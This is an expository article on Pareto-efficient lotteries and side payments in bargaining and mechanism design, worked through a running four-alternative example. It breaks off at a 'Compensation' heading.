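# Efficient lotteries with and without side payments: how money changes the Pareto frontier

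## Alternatives, lotteries, money and the meaning of efficiency

When several parties must choose one course of action but disagree about which is best, they can compromise in two common ways. They can let chance decide, at odds they agree on beforehand, or some of them can pay the others to go along. Game theorists call the first a lottery and the second a side payment. An agreement is Pareto efficient if no other agreement open to the parties is better for one of them and at least as good for all. Which agreements are efficient depends a good deal on whether the parties can pay each other.

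Suppose a painting is worth $30 to its owner and $50 to somebody else. Without money, the owner can only keep the painting or give it to the other person. Both people want it, so neither outcome is better for both, and both outcomes are efficient even though one person values the painting more. Cavallo (2014), in *Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money*, points out that without transfers, every way of allocating a single item that everybody wants is efficient, which leaves efficiency "contentless as an objective".

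If the buyer can pay, a sale at $40 makes each of them $10 better off than no sale, so leaving the painting with its owner is no longer efficient. Giving it to the buyer for nothing is still efficient, because any change would make the buyer worse off. The owner would never agree to this, so an outcome can be efficient without being acceptable to both.

### Lotteries and utility

An alternative is one of the finitely many things the parties can jointly choose, excluding money. A lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives. A party's ranking of the alternatives does not determine how much it likes a lottery, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C might or might not prefer a coin toss between A and C to getting B for sure.

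John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the missing measure in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, built a theory of two-party bargaining on it. Nash assumes that a person can compare any two prospects, and does so consistently. He also assumes that some mixture of a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good as any prospect between them, and that replacing one part of a lottery by something equally good leaves its attraction unchanged. It follows that there is a utility function u with

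u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

for every probability p. The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its alternatives, weighted by their chances, or its expected utility for short.

Suppose a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is 1 for A, the best alternative, 0.7 for B, and 0 for C, the worst. The person is then indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The values 1 and 0 are arbitrary, because if u represents the person's preferences, so does au + b for any a greater than zero, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. So these utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that one person gains more from an agreement than another.

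A party's disagreement payoff, or outside option, is what it gets if the talks fail. Since the zero point of each party's utility scale is arbitrary, Nash sets both disagreement payoffs to zero. The unit of each party's scale remains arbitrary.

With two parties, a diagram can show all of this. Each alternative is a point, with the first party's utility on the horizontal axis and the second party's on the vertical axis. A lottery between two alternatives lies on the straight line joining their points, halfway along if the chances are equal and closer to the more likely alternative otherwise. A feasible point is efficient if no other feasible point gives one party more utility without giving the other less. The efficient points form the Pareto frontier, which for lotteries without side payments is a chain of straight segments or, in special cases, a single point. Changing the unit of one party's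 utility stretches or shrinks the diagram along that party's axis but does not change which agreements are efficient.

### Money as a common scale

Nash's barter example shows what traders lose without a common unit. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each good has a utility for each of them, and the utility of a set of goods is the sum of their utilities. Nash's theory selects the bargain with the largest product of the two gains. Bill gives up the book, whip, ball and bat, and gets the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

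If Bill keeps the ball instead, which has utility 2 for him and 1 for Jack, Bill's gain rises from 12 to 14 and Jack's falls from 5 to 4. Neither bargain is better for both. Adding their gains doesn't show which bargain is better, because the ranking depends on the scale chosen for each person's utility. The total is 18 if Bill keeps the ball and 17 if Jack gets it, but tripling all of Jack's utilities, which leaves his preferences unchanged, makes the totals 26 and 27.

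If the same numbers are dollars and the two can pay each other, Bill can keep the ball and give Jack $1.50. Their gains are then $12.50 and $5.50, so both do better than in the bargain that was efficient under barter. The total gain is one dollar higher, and they can now share that dollar.

The assumption behind this calculation is quasi-linear utility. A party's utility is the value it puts on the alternative, in money, plus the money it holds:

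uᵢ = vᵢ(a) + mᵢ

where a is the alternative, vᵢ(a) its value to party i, and mᵢ that party's money. One unit of money is then worth the same to everyone, however much they have. The Nobel prize committee's survey of the field, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), puts the condition as the absence of income effects: growing richer does not change what a party would pay for one alternative over another. Applied to lotteries, the formula also makes the parties neutral towards risk, so that a coin toss for $100 is worth exactly $50 to them.

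Nash offered this as an approximation that is good when utility is roughly linear over the amounts at stake. It seems reasonable for a ball and a whip, but it is a poor description of a payment that would ruin one party and barely affect the other.

An outcome is now an allocation, which consists of an alternative and a division of the parties' money. A side payment moves money from one party to another without changing the total. This is why, as Cavallo notes, when utility is quasi-linear and the parties can pay each other freely, efficiency amounts to choosing a utilitarian alternative, one that maximises the sum of the parties' values.

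Measuring everyone's utility in money rules out rescaling each party's utility separately. Tripling Jack's utility would still represent his preferences correctly, but a dollar would then add three units to his utility and one to Bill's, so the sum of their utilities would no longer be in dollars. Adding a constant to either party's utility is still allowed, as is converting both utilities to another currency.

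Parties can also measure value in money when they can't pay each other. They may know to the dollar what each alternative is worth to them but have no cash, or the law may forbid the payment. A money scale therefore makes sense even where a lottery is the only way to compromise.

### A running example

Two parties can choose among four alternatives, with payoffs in money. If they fail to agree, each gets 2.

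| | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 6 |
| Disagreement | 2 | 2 |

In the utility diagram, with x for disagreement, the points lie as follows.

```
Party 2
8 | C
7 |
6 |             D
5 |                             B
4 |
3 |
2 |         x
1 |
0 |                                         A
  +--------------------------------------------
    0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10


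Party 1
```

B and D are better than disagreement for both parties. A is worse than disagreement for party 2, who would get nothing from it but can get 2 by walking away. Similarly, party 1 would get nothing from C and would do better by walking away. Yet an equal chance of A and C gives party 1 an expected 5 and party 2 an expected 4, which is better than disagreement for both.

### Private information and mechanisms

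The table assumes that both parties know all its numbers. In practice, party 1 may not know how much party 2 likes B, or what party 2 could get elsewhere. A party's private information about such things is called its type, and the other parties can only assign probabilities to it. To reach an agreement that suits the parties' real preferences, someone has to find out what those preferences are.

A mechanism is a rule that turns the parties' reports into a lottery and, where money is allowed, payments. The definition goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Auctions, votes and haggling all fit his description.

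But people may lie about how much they value an object. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), illustrates this with a seller and a buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Trade can benefit both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. In an obvious mechanism, both report their values and trade at the price halfway between the two reports whenever the buyer's is higher.

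A seller whose value is $0 expects an honest buyer, whose value is equally likely to be $20 or $100. If the seller tells the truth, he sells for $10 or $50, an average of $30. If he claims a value of $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, an average of $45, so he lies.

A mechanism is incentive compatible when truthful reporting is each party's best reply to truthful reporting by the others, and splitting the difference fails this test. (Hurwicz's own version, from 1972, was stricter: telling the truth had to be best whatever the others did.)

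The revelation principle implies that a procedure in which people bluff cannot do better than the best incentive-compatible mechanism. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism in which the parties truthfully report their types and every combination of types leads to the same outcome.

The proof starts with an equilibrium of the original mechanism and adds a mediator. The parties tell the mediator their types, and the mediator works out the message each would have sent in that equilibrium and carries out the result. If a party could gain by reporting a false type, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending the message that the false type would have sent. But in an equilibrium nobody can gain by changing only their own message, so honesty is a best reply.

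For example, splitting the difference has an equilibrium in which the seller always claims 80 and the buyer is honest. In Myerson's account, the equivalent truthful mechanism ignores the seller's report and sells the object for $90 exactly when the buyer reports 100. Neither party has a reason to lie under that rule, because it already treats the seller as having claimed 80.

Allan Gibbard formulated a first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, extended it later in the decade. The principle is useful because finding the best result that any mechanism can achieve requires searching only the mechanisms in which truth-telling is an equilibrium. These mechanisms may also have other equilibria, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that participants might play a worse one.

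The parties must also be willing to take part. A mechanism is individually rational, or satisfies the participation constraint, if it gives every type at least its disagreement payoff in expectation. Van Damme and Lang (2024) explain in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* that this must hold for every type, not just on average, because the players already know their types when bargaining begins and each can force disagreement alone.

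Incentive constraints also call for two standards of comparison. The first-best is the best of all feasible rules, as if the parties' private information were known, and the second-best is the best of the feasible rules that are also incentive compatible.

### Three moments for judging efficiency

When types are private, whether a rule is better for a party can depend on when the party evaluates it. A seller may like a rule before he knows what the object is worth to him and dislike it once he does. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, two for each of three moments of evaluation: ex ante, before anyone knows their type; interim, when each party knows only its own; and ex post, when all types are known. At each moment one can compare a rule with every feasible rule, which gives classical efficiency,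 or only with those that satisfy the incentive constraints, which gives incentive efficiency.

Whether a rule is efficient can depend on whether we evaluate it before or after uncertainty is resolved, even when nobody can lie. Suppose Ann and Ben have one theatre ticket between them and no money. The play is equally likely to be a tragedy or a farce. The ticket is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben if it is a tragedy, and 1 to Ann and 10 to Ben if it is a farce. A rule that gives Ben the ticket for a tragedy and Ann the ticket for a farce is efficient ex post, because taking the ticket from whoever holds it makes that person worse off. But the rule is inefficient ex ante, because it is worth 0.5 to each of them, while the reverse rule is worth 5 to each.

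Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) establish the general relation in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*. With finitely many states, a rule is ex-ante efficient exactly when it maximises the same weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with positive weights, in every state. Ex-post efficiency allows the weights to differ between states. Giving Ben the ticket for the tragedy requires a weight on Ben at least ten times Ann's, and giving Ann the ticket for the farce requires the reverse, so no single pair of weights supports both. Ex-ante efficiency therefore implies ex-post efficiency, but the converse fails.

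With incentive constraints, Myerson's seller and buyer again serve as the illustration. Call a trader weak if he or she has much to gain from trade (the seller at 0, the buyer at 100) and strong otherwise. Myerson considers plans in which two weak traders always trade at $50, two strong ones never trade, and a weak trader facing a strong one trades with probability q and makes a profit of y if they do. For a weak trader to be honest, q can be at most 25/(50 − y). For a strong trader to take part, y can be at most 20. Three of the plans that use the highest q allowed are:

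| Weak trader's profit y against a strong one | Chance of trade q | Strong type expects | Weak type expects | Average before types are known | Chance of missing a beneficial trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5/6 | $0 | $33.33 | $16.67 | 1/12 |
| $10 | 5/8 | $3.13 | $28.13 | $15.63 | 3/16 |
| $0 | 1/2 | $5 | $25 | $15 | 1/4 |

Traders who do not yet know their types would choose the plan with y = 20, which is ex-ante incentive efficient. A trader who knows that he is strong gets nothing from it and would rather have y = 0. All three plans are interim incentive efficient, because no incentive-compatible plan that the traders would join is better for every type of both traders. None of the three is ex-post efficient in the classical sense, because even under the best of them the traders miss one beneficial trade in every twelve meetings. Myerson shows that no mechanism the traders would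 join can lower that figure.

Whether to assess efficiency ex ante, interim or ex post depends on who is judging. Ex-ante efficiency suits people who write rules before they know which side they will be on. Bargainers usually know their own types already, which is a reason to use interim efficiency. Van Damme and Lang also argue for ex-post efficiency, because parties who can see that the outcome is wasteful will want to renegotiate it, and if they foresee this they may refuse the mechanism at the start. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which the parties may unanimously reject even an incentive-efficient rule. They call a rule durable if it can resist such a rejection, and prove that rules both efficient and durable exist.

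## The efficient set when the parties can only randomise

The easiest case to start with is two parties who know each other's payoffs, cannot pay each other, and can only choose an alternative or agree on a lottery. In the running example, the utilities of parties 1 and 2 are (10, 0) from A, (7, 5) from B, (0, 8) from C and (3, 6) from D.

One outcome dominates another if it is better for at least one party and at least as good for all. If the parties had to choose one of the four outcomes for certain, all four would be efficient, because party 1 ranks them A, B, D, C and party 2 ranks them in the opposite order. Once the parties can use lotteries, D is no longer efficient, but A, B and C still are.

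### From scattered points to a polygon

A lottery that puts probability q on B and the rest on C gives the parties (7q, 8 − 3q), a point on the straight line between C and B.

The parties can run a lottery over three alternatives in two stages, first drawing between A and B and then between the result and C. The first draw can produce any point on the line AB, and the second can produce any point on the line from that point to C. As the point on AB moves from one end to the other, these lines sweep out the whole triangle ABC.

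D lies inside the triangle, so it does not enlarge the set of expected payoffs the parties can reach, as a fourth alternative usually would. A lottery with chances of 5/26 for A, 4/26 for B and 17/26 for C already gives D's payoffs of (3, 6).

The result is the convex hull of the points, the smallest set that contains them and every straight line between two of its members. With two parties and finitely many alternatives, its boundary is like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Every corner is at a pin, so the parties can reach it by choosing one alternative with certainty.

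The Pareto frontier consists of the sides CB and BA. Points on side AC, other than its ends, are inefficient because the parties can move from them into the triangle and both get higher payoffs. From C to B, party 1 gains 7 and party 2 loses 3, a slope of −3/7. From B to A, party 1 gains 3 and party 2 loses 5, a slope of −5/3.

Such a chain always gets steeper from left to right. If it became flatter at some point, a lottery between points on either side would be better for both parties than that point. For example, the path from C through D to B has a slope of −2/3 before D and −1/4 after it, so some lottery between C and B is better for both parties than D.

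To dominate D, a lottery between B and C must give party 1 at least 3 and party 2 at least 6. The first condition requires q to be at least 3/7, and the second requires it to be at most 2/3. Any q in that range works. For example, q = 1/2 gives (3.5, 6.5).

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities already include each party's attitude to risk, so party 1 has no additional reason to prefer D because it guarantees 3 while the coin toss could leave party 1 with nothing. A party that disliked the gamble would have different numbers in the table. But the calculation assumes that the loser accepts the result. If party 1 can still walk away with 2 after the coin selects C, the toss is effectively between B and disagreement, and is worth only 3.5 to party 2, who would rather have D.

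The disagreement payoffs also limit which efficient lotteries the parties would accept beforehand. Party 2 would accept at most a 60% chance of A when the other possibility is B, and that lottery gives payoffs of (8.8, 2). Party 1 needs at least a 2/7 chance of B when the other possibility is C. Both parties would accept any lottery on the frontier between these two limits.

### Corners and welfare weights

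Another way to find the frontier is to give each party a positive welfare weight, w₁ and w₂, and find the outcome with the highest weighted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. Only the ratio r = w₁/w₂ matters, so party 2's weight can be set to 1. The weighted sum is then 10r for A, 7r + 5 for B, 8 for C and 3r + 6 for D. B has a higher sum than C when r is above 3/7, and a higher sum than A when r is below 5/3.

| Party 1's weight divided by party 2's | Outcomes with the highest weighted sum |
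|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | C |
| Exactly 3/7 | B, C and every lottery between them |
| Between 3/7 and 5/3 | B |
| Exactly 5/3 | A, B and every lottery between them |
| Above 5/3 | A |

D never comes first, because it beats B only when r is below 1/4 and beats C only when r is above 2/3. (The fraction 3/7 also appeared above as a probability, which is a coincidence.)

In the diagram, the outcomes with a given weighted sum lie on a line of slope −r. Moving this line up and to the right increases the sum, so the best outcomes are the last points it touches before leaving the triangle. At a corner, the line can tilt and still touch the same point last, so a range of weights selects the same alternative. An edge is selected only when the line is parallel to it, and then every point on the edge is equally good. An observer who sees the parties choose a corner can therefore infer only a range for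 the weights, while weights that select an edge do not determine which lottery on it the parties should choose.

Using the weights doesn't require comparing the two parties' utilities. Tripling party 2's utilities only raises the two critical ratios from 3/7 and 5/3 to 9/7 and 5. A weight of 2 for party 1 therefore doesn't mean that party 1 matters twice as much, unless something outside the theory fixes the units.

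*In the Pareto-optimised crowd, be sure to know your place* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2011) compares the weights to exchange rates between currencies. Suppose each pair among three people plays a separate game and maximises a weighted sum of its two members' utilities. If persons 1 and 2 count a unit of 2's utility as two units of 1's, and persons 2 and 3 count a unit of 3's as two of 2's, then persons 3 and 1 should count a unit of 3's as four of 1's. When the frontiers are smooth curves, any other rate means that all three people could gain by changing the outcomes of the games together. At a corner, several rates lead to the same outcome, so other rates can also be efficient.

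### A test for any lottery

With two parties and four alternatives, a drawing is enough to find the frontier. With more parties, or hundreds of alternatives, it takes a calculation. To test a lottery p, look for another lottery q that gives every party at least as much, and make the total gain as large as possible. If sᵢ stands for the gain of party i, the problem is:

```
maximise     s₁ + s₂ + ... + sₙ

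subject to   Σₐ q(a)·uᵢ(a) = uᵢ(p) + sᵢ     for every party i
             Σₐ q(a) = 1
             q(a) ≥ 0                       for every alternative a
             sᵢ ≥ 0                         for every party i
```

This is a linear programme, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear, so computers can solve it quickly. The lottery p is efficient exactly when the largest possible total gain is zero. Changing the units of someone's utility can change the size of a positive gain but cannot make it zero.

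For D, the two constraints are 10q(A) + 7q(B) + 3q(D) = 3 + s₁ and 5q(B) + 8q(C) + 6q(D) = 6 + s₂. The lottery with the largest total gain, s₁ + s₂, puts 2/3 on B and 1/3 on C. Party 2 still gets 6 and party 1 gets 14/3 instead of 3, a total gain of 5/3, so D is not efficient. For B, the largest total gain is zero, so B is efficient.

The programme also yields a proof that every efficient lottery maximises a weighted sum in which all the weights are strictly positive. Take any weights that are all at least 1. Write W(q) for the weighted sum of utilities under lottery q, and M for the highest weighted sum that any alternative achieves. Then for any lottery q that satisfies the constraints,

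s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ = W(q) − W(p) ≤ M − W(p).

The first step holds because no gain is negative and every weight is at least 1. The last step holds because a lottery's weighted sum is an average of its alternatives' weighted sums, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. So for every choice of weights, the total gain is at most M − W(p).

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the lowest of these ceilings equals the largest gain, and some set of weights gives that ceiling. If p is efficient, the largest gain is zero, so W(p) = M for some set of weights. Thus p maximises the weighted sum for those weights, which are all at least 1 and therefore positive. Conversely, if p maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, no outcome can dominate it, because a dominating outcome would have a higher sum.

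For D, the lowest ceiling comes from weights of 1 for party 1 and 7/3 for party 2. Under these weights, B and C both score 56/3 and D scores 51/3, so the ceiling is 5/3, which equals the gain the programme gives.

*Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (van Rossum and Dollevoet, 2025) gives a different proof. It starts from two flat-sided sets, the feasible points and the points at least as good for everyone as the efficient one. These sets meet only at the efficient point, so a plane can separate them and touch the second set only there. If the plane's weight on party i were zero or less, a point one unit better for party i alone would lie on the plane or on its feasible side, which is impossible. Becker, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting*, trace the result to work on optimisation by Arthur Geoffrion in 1968 and Heinz Isermann in 1974.

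The weights can also be used to prove that an alternative is efficient. To check that B is efficient, a reader can give the parties equal weights, add up their utilities for each alternative (10, 12, 8 and 9), and see that B has the highest total.

### Why the number of alternatives has to be finite

With infinitely many alternatives, the frontier can be curved, and an efficient outcome may then require giving someone a weight of exactly zero. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two people share one unit of each of two goods. Person 1's utility is the amount of the first good he gets. Person 2's utility is her amount of the second good plus the square root of her amount of the first.

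Suppose person 1 gets all of the first good and person 2 all of the second, so that each has a utility of 1. This allocation is efficient because person 1 cannot have more than 1, and taking any of the first good away from him makes him worse off.

Now suppose person 1 has a weight of 1 and person 2 has a small positive weight ε. Moving an amount t of the first good to person 2 changes the weighted sum by ε√t − t, which is positive whenever t is between 0 and ε². With ε = 0.1, for example, moving any amount less than a hundredth of the good raises the sum. For every positive ε, some small enough transfer raises the sum, so no positive weight on person 2 supports the original division.

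A weight of zero does support it, but also supports throwing the second good away. Allowing zero weights therefore admits some inefficient outcomes, while requiring positive weights excludes some efficient ones. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) notes that the rightmost point of a round disc has the same problem.

Che and colleagues solve it by maximising in rounds. In the example, a planner first maximises person 1's utility alone, and then, among the divisions that achieve this, maximises a positively weighted sum of both people's utilities. They prove that for any closed and convex set of feasible utilities, an outcome is efficient if and only if it remains after some such sequence of rounds. The number of rounds need not exceed the number of parties, no weight is negative, and all weights in the last round are positive.

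Letting positive weights shrink towards zero doesn't always work as a substitute. Every efficient outcome is a limit of outcomes that maximise sums with positive weights, but with three or more people such a limit can be inefficient.

None of this arises with finitely many alternatives. If the first good comes only in hundredths, the smallest possible transfer is 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 on person 2 is low enough to support the division. Finer units require smaller weights, but the weights remain positive as long as there is a smallest unit.

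### Which lotteries are efficient

An efficient lottery has the highest weighted sum for some positive weights. Its weighted sum is an average over the alternatives it might select, so it can be the highest only if all those alternatives tie for first place under the same weights. Conversely, if they tie for first place, every lottery over them is efficient. Efficiency therefore depends only on a lottery's support, which is the set of alternatives it might select, and not on the exact probabilities, which determine how much each party gets.

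A mixture of two efficient alternatives can therefore be inefficient. An even chance of A and C gives (5, 4), which is worse for both parties than B at (7, 5). A maximises the weighted sum only when the ratio of the weights is at least 5/3, and C only when it is at most 3/7, so no weights make both optimal.

In the running example, any lottery that gives both A and C some chance is inefficient. Suppose A and C each have a 1% chance and B has a 98% chance. Moving both 1% chances to B raises party 1's expected utility by 0.04 and party 2's by 0.02. Moving equal probability from A and C to B improves every other such lottery for both parties too. The efficient lotteries are therefore exactly those over A and B and those over B and C, including the three sure alternatives.

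The tie also limits how many alternatives an efficient lottery can mix. Suppose k alternatives tie, and compare each of the others with the first. This gives k − 1 equations that the weights must satisfy:

w₁(u₁(aⱼ) − u₁(a₁)) + … + wₙ(uₙ(aⱼ) − uₙ(a₁)) = 0, for j = 2, …, k.

There are n weights, but only their ratios matter, which leaves n − 1 quantities to adjust. If a lottery mixes more than n alternatives, there are more equations than adjustable quantities, and the only solution sets every weight to zero unless the payoffs happen to make some equations redundant. So with n parties, an efficient lottery generically mixes at most n alternatives. "Generically" means for all payoffs except a set that a tiny random change would almost surely move them out of. Arieli and colleagues prove a more general bound that covers lotteries in many states at once.

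Suppose three friends are choosing a restaurant. Each has a favourite worth 1 to that person and 0 to the other two. The three favourites tie under equal weights, so any lottery over them is efficient. Then a fourth restaurant opens that is worth 0.4 to everyone. Only equal weights make the three favourites tie, and under those weights the fourth scores 1.2 against 1 for each favourite, so no lottery over all three favourites is efficient any more. If each favourite has an equal chance, each friend expects only 1/3, less than the 0.4 from the new restaurant. All four restaurants could appear in one efficient lottery only if the fourth's values to the three friends added up to exactly 1.

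Such ties can follow from the structure of the problem. If the alternatives are different ways of dividing a fixed prize, and each party's utility equals the amount they receive, then all the alternatives tie under equal weights. Every lottery over them is therefore efficient, no matter how many alternatives it mixes.

### Sure alternatives that lose to a lottery

D is efficient among sure alternatives but not among lotteries. Researchers in voting and fair division call an outcome that is efficient among lotteries fractionally Pareto efficient, because it is compared with fractional mixtures of outcomes too. Becker and colleagues give an example in which two voters choose among three candidates. The first candidate is worth 1 to each voter, and each of the other two is worth 3 to one voter and 0 to the other. No candidate dominates the first, but a coin toss between the other two is worth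 1.5 to each voter in expectation.

The gap can be larger when voters elect a committee. In one example with two seats, each voter approves of exactly one member of the chosen committee, and every other committee leaves some voter with nobody they approve of. But each voter also approves of three of five other candidates, so drawing two of those five at random gives every voter an average of 6/5 approved members. For committees of k members, a lottery can give every voter almost k times as many approved members on average.

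One objection is that a real committee cannot include a fraction of a candidate, so comparing it with fractional committees sets an unrealistic standard. Becker and colleagues reply that fractional efficiency matters even if nobody ever holds a draw. They show that a committee is fractionally efficient exactly when it stays efficient after every candidate is replaced by any number of identical copies and the number of seats grows in proportion. An efficient committee that fails this test is efficient only because the options come in large units. For example, a funding body's portfolio of projects may be efficient for the proposals as submitted, but not once each project can be divided into parts that the body can fund separately. The objection has little force in any case for parties who can hold a binding draw, because they can actually choose the mixture.

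Rules that favour equality can choose an alternative that a lottery dominates. In the two-voter example, a rule that chooses the candidate with the highest minimum utility, or the highest product of utilities, picks the first candidate, which the coin toss dominates. Proportional approval voting, a method for electing representative committees, can also choose a committee that a lottery would improve on for every voter. Parties who want an equal outcome and are willing to randomise should therefore apply their standard of equality to the expected utilities of lotteries as well as to sure alternatives.

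In some problems, lotteries never beat an efficient sure outcome. Van Rossum and Dollevoet prove this for assigning objects to people when each person gets at most one. The reason is fairly simple if nobody is indifferent between objects. Any efficient assignment results from letting people pick in some order. If the first person to pick gets an enormous weight, the second a much smaller one, and so on, that assignment maximises the weighted sum. But two efficient assignments may need different weights, so a lottery between them can still be inefficient.

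### When only rankings are available

So far the utilities have been numbers on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. But people often know only how they rank the alternatives, and many voting and assignment procedures use only these rankings. Rankings are still enough to compare some lotteries. One lottery stochastically dominates another for a party if, for every alternative, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome at least as good as that alternative, and a strictly higher chance for at least one alternative.

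Suppose a party ranks the alternatives x₁, x₂, …, xₘ from best to worst, and let Pⱼ and Qⱼ be the chances that lotteries p and q select one of the top j. Rearranging the expected utilities gives

u(p) − u(q) = Σⱼ (u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₊₁))·(Pⱼ − Qⱼ), for j = 1, …, m − 1.

The first bracket is never negative, so if p gives at least as high a chance of the top j as q does for every j, then p is at least as good as q for every utility function that fits the ranking. If p gives a lower chance of the top j for some j, then q is better under a utility function that is close to 1 for the top j and close to 0 for the rest. Therefore p stochastically dominates q exactly when p is at least as good as q under every utility function that fits the ranking, as Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) show in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*.

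A lottery is ordinally efficient if no other lottery stochastically dominates it for one party and, for every other party, either dominates it or gives the same chance of reaching each level of that party's ranking. Brandl and colleagues test for this with a linear programme that uses cumulative chances in place of expected utilities. As before, the result depends only on the lottery's support.

Ordinal efficiency can rule out lotteries that look harmless. In an example of theirs, four people choose among alternatives W, X, Y and Z:

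| Person | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W and Y | | X and Z |
| 2 | X and Z | | W and Y |
| 3 | W and Z | X | Y |
| 4 | X and Y | W | Z |

Random serial dictatorship is a popular procedure in which people take turns, in random order, narrowing the options down to their favourites among those that remain. Here it selects W and X with probability 7/24 each, and Y and Z with probability 5/24 each. Each of these alternatives is efficient on its own. But a coin toss between W and X is better than this lottery, however intense anyone's preferences are. It gives everyone the same 1/2 chance of a best alternative as before, leaves persons 1 and 2 equally well off, and removes the risk that persons 3 and 4 get their worst alternative.

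In the running example, the parties rank the four alternatives in opposite orders, so a lottery that stochastically dominates another for party 1 is dominated by it for party 2. Every lottery is therefore ordinally efficient, including D for certain and the 50–50 lottery between A and C, although both are inefficient given the utilities in the table.

An ordinally efficient lottery is efficient for some utilities that fit the parties' rankings, but these may not be their real utilities. In *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2024) therefore argue that ordinal efficiency, the usual definition, is too weak. They call it ambiguous efficiency, and call a lottery unambiguously efficient if it is efficient for all utilities that fit the rankings.

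In one example, three people all rank object a above b and b above c. Person 1 has an equal chance of a or c, and each of the others has a 1/4 chance of a, a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c. This lottery is ordinally efficient. But suppose everyone values a at 1 and c at 0, while person 1 values b at 0.9 and the others value it at 0.1. If person 1 instead takes b for certain and the others toss a coin for a and c, person 1's expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and each other person's rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

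In the running example, only A for certain and C for certain meet the stricter standard of being efficient whatever the utilities, and each gives one party its worst alternative. If a lottery gives both A and C some chance, B would be better for both parties if they liked it almost as much as their favourite. If a lottery might select B or D, splitting that chance equally between A and C would make both parties better off if they cared only about their favourite. An adviser who recommends B over a coin toss between A and C therefore has to know how strongly the parties feel about B, which can't be learned from their rankings.

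## The efficient set when money moves freely

Suppose now that the two parties in the running example can pay each other any amount, and that their utilities are quasi-linear. The parties' utilities add up to 10 for A, 12 for B, 8 for C and 9 for D, so B is the utilitarian alternative.

If the parties were about to choose C, which gives them (0, 8), they could instead choose B and have party 1 pay 3.5 to party 2. That gives (3.5, 8.5), which is better for both. Any other payment between 3 and 7 would also leave both better off than C. If they were about to choose A, which gives (10, 0), they could choose B and have party 2 pay 4 to party 1. That gives (11, 1), which is also better for both.

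In general, with quasi-linear utility and unlimited money, an allocation is efficient exactly when its alternative maximises the sum of the parties' values, however the parties divide their money.

To prove this, let V(a) = v₁(a) + … + vₙ(a). A side payment adds to one party's utility what it takes from another's, so the total utility of an allocation is V(a) plus the parties' total money, whoever holds it. If V(a) is the highest possible, no allocation can dominate one that uses a, because a dominating allocation would have higher total utility.

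Now suppose that another alternative b has a higher sum, so that V(b) = V(a) + s for some positive s. The parties can switch to b and give each party i the payment

cᵢ = vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b) + s/n,

where a negative number means that the party pays. These payments add up to V(a) − V(b) + s = 0, so the parties need no outside money. Each party ends up with s/n more than before, so the original allocation was not efficient.

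For the move from C to B, s is 4. Party 1 pays 5, the parties get (2, 10), and each gains 2. Party 1 must have 5 to spend, but as van Damme and Lang note, work on transferable utility usually assumes that such budget limits never matter.

If party 1 pays party 2 an amount t, B gives (7 − t, 5 + t). A negative t means party 2 pays. The frontier is therefore the line u₁ + u₂ = 12, which has a slope of −1. Any other alternative with a total of 12 would also lie on this line and be efficient.

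Some points on the line are agreements that one party would reject. Each party can get 2 by walking away, so party 1 would pay at most 5 for B and party 2 at most 3. The acceptable part of the line runs from (2, 10) to (10, 2). Party 2 prefers (11, 1) to A but would rather walk away than accept either.

### More attainable utilities, fewer efficient alternatives

When the parties can transfer money freely, they can attain more combinations of utilities, but fewer alternatives are efficient. In the example, the parties can reach only the triangle ABC with lotteries alone, while payments let them reach every point on or below the line. A, B and C are all efficient without money, but only B is efficient with it.

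Every alternative that is efficient when money moves freely is also efficient without money. Suppose a is efficient with money, so that it has the highest sum of values, V(a). If some lottery dominated a without money, the lottery's expected sum would be higher than V(a). This is impossible, because the expected sum is an average over the alternatives the lottery might select, and none of them has a higher sum than a.

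This also follows from the welfare weights. They can be any positive numbers without money, but they must be equal when money moves freely, because otherwise the parties could raise the weighted sum without limit by moving money to whoever has the larger weight. Among A, B and C, only B's range of weight ratios, from 3/7 to 5/3, includes equal weights.

So when the parties know each other's preferences, side payments never make a dominated alternative efficient. For example, D with a payment of 3 from party 1 to party 2 gives (0, 9), but B with a payment of 4 gives (3, 9), which is just as good for party 2 and better for party 1.

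### Compensation

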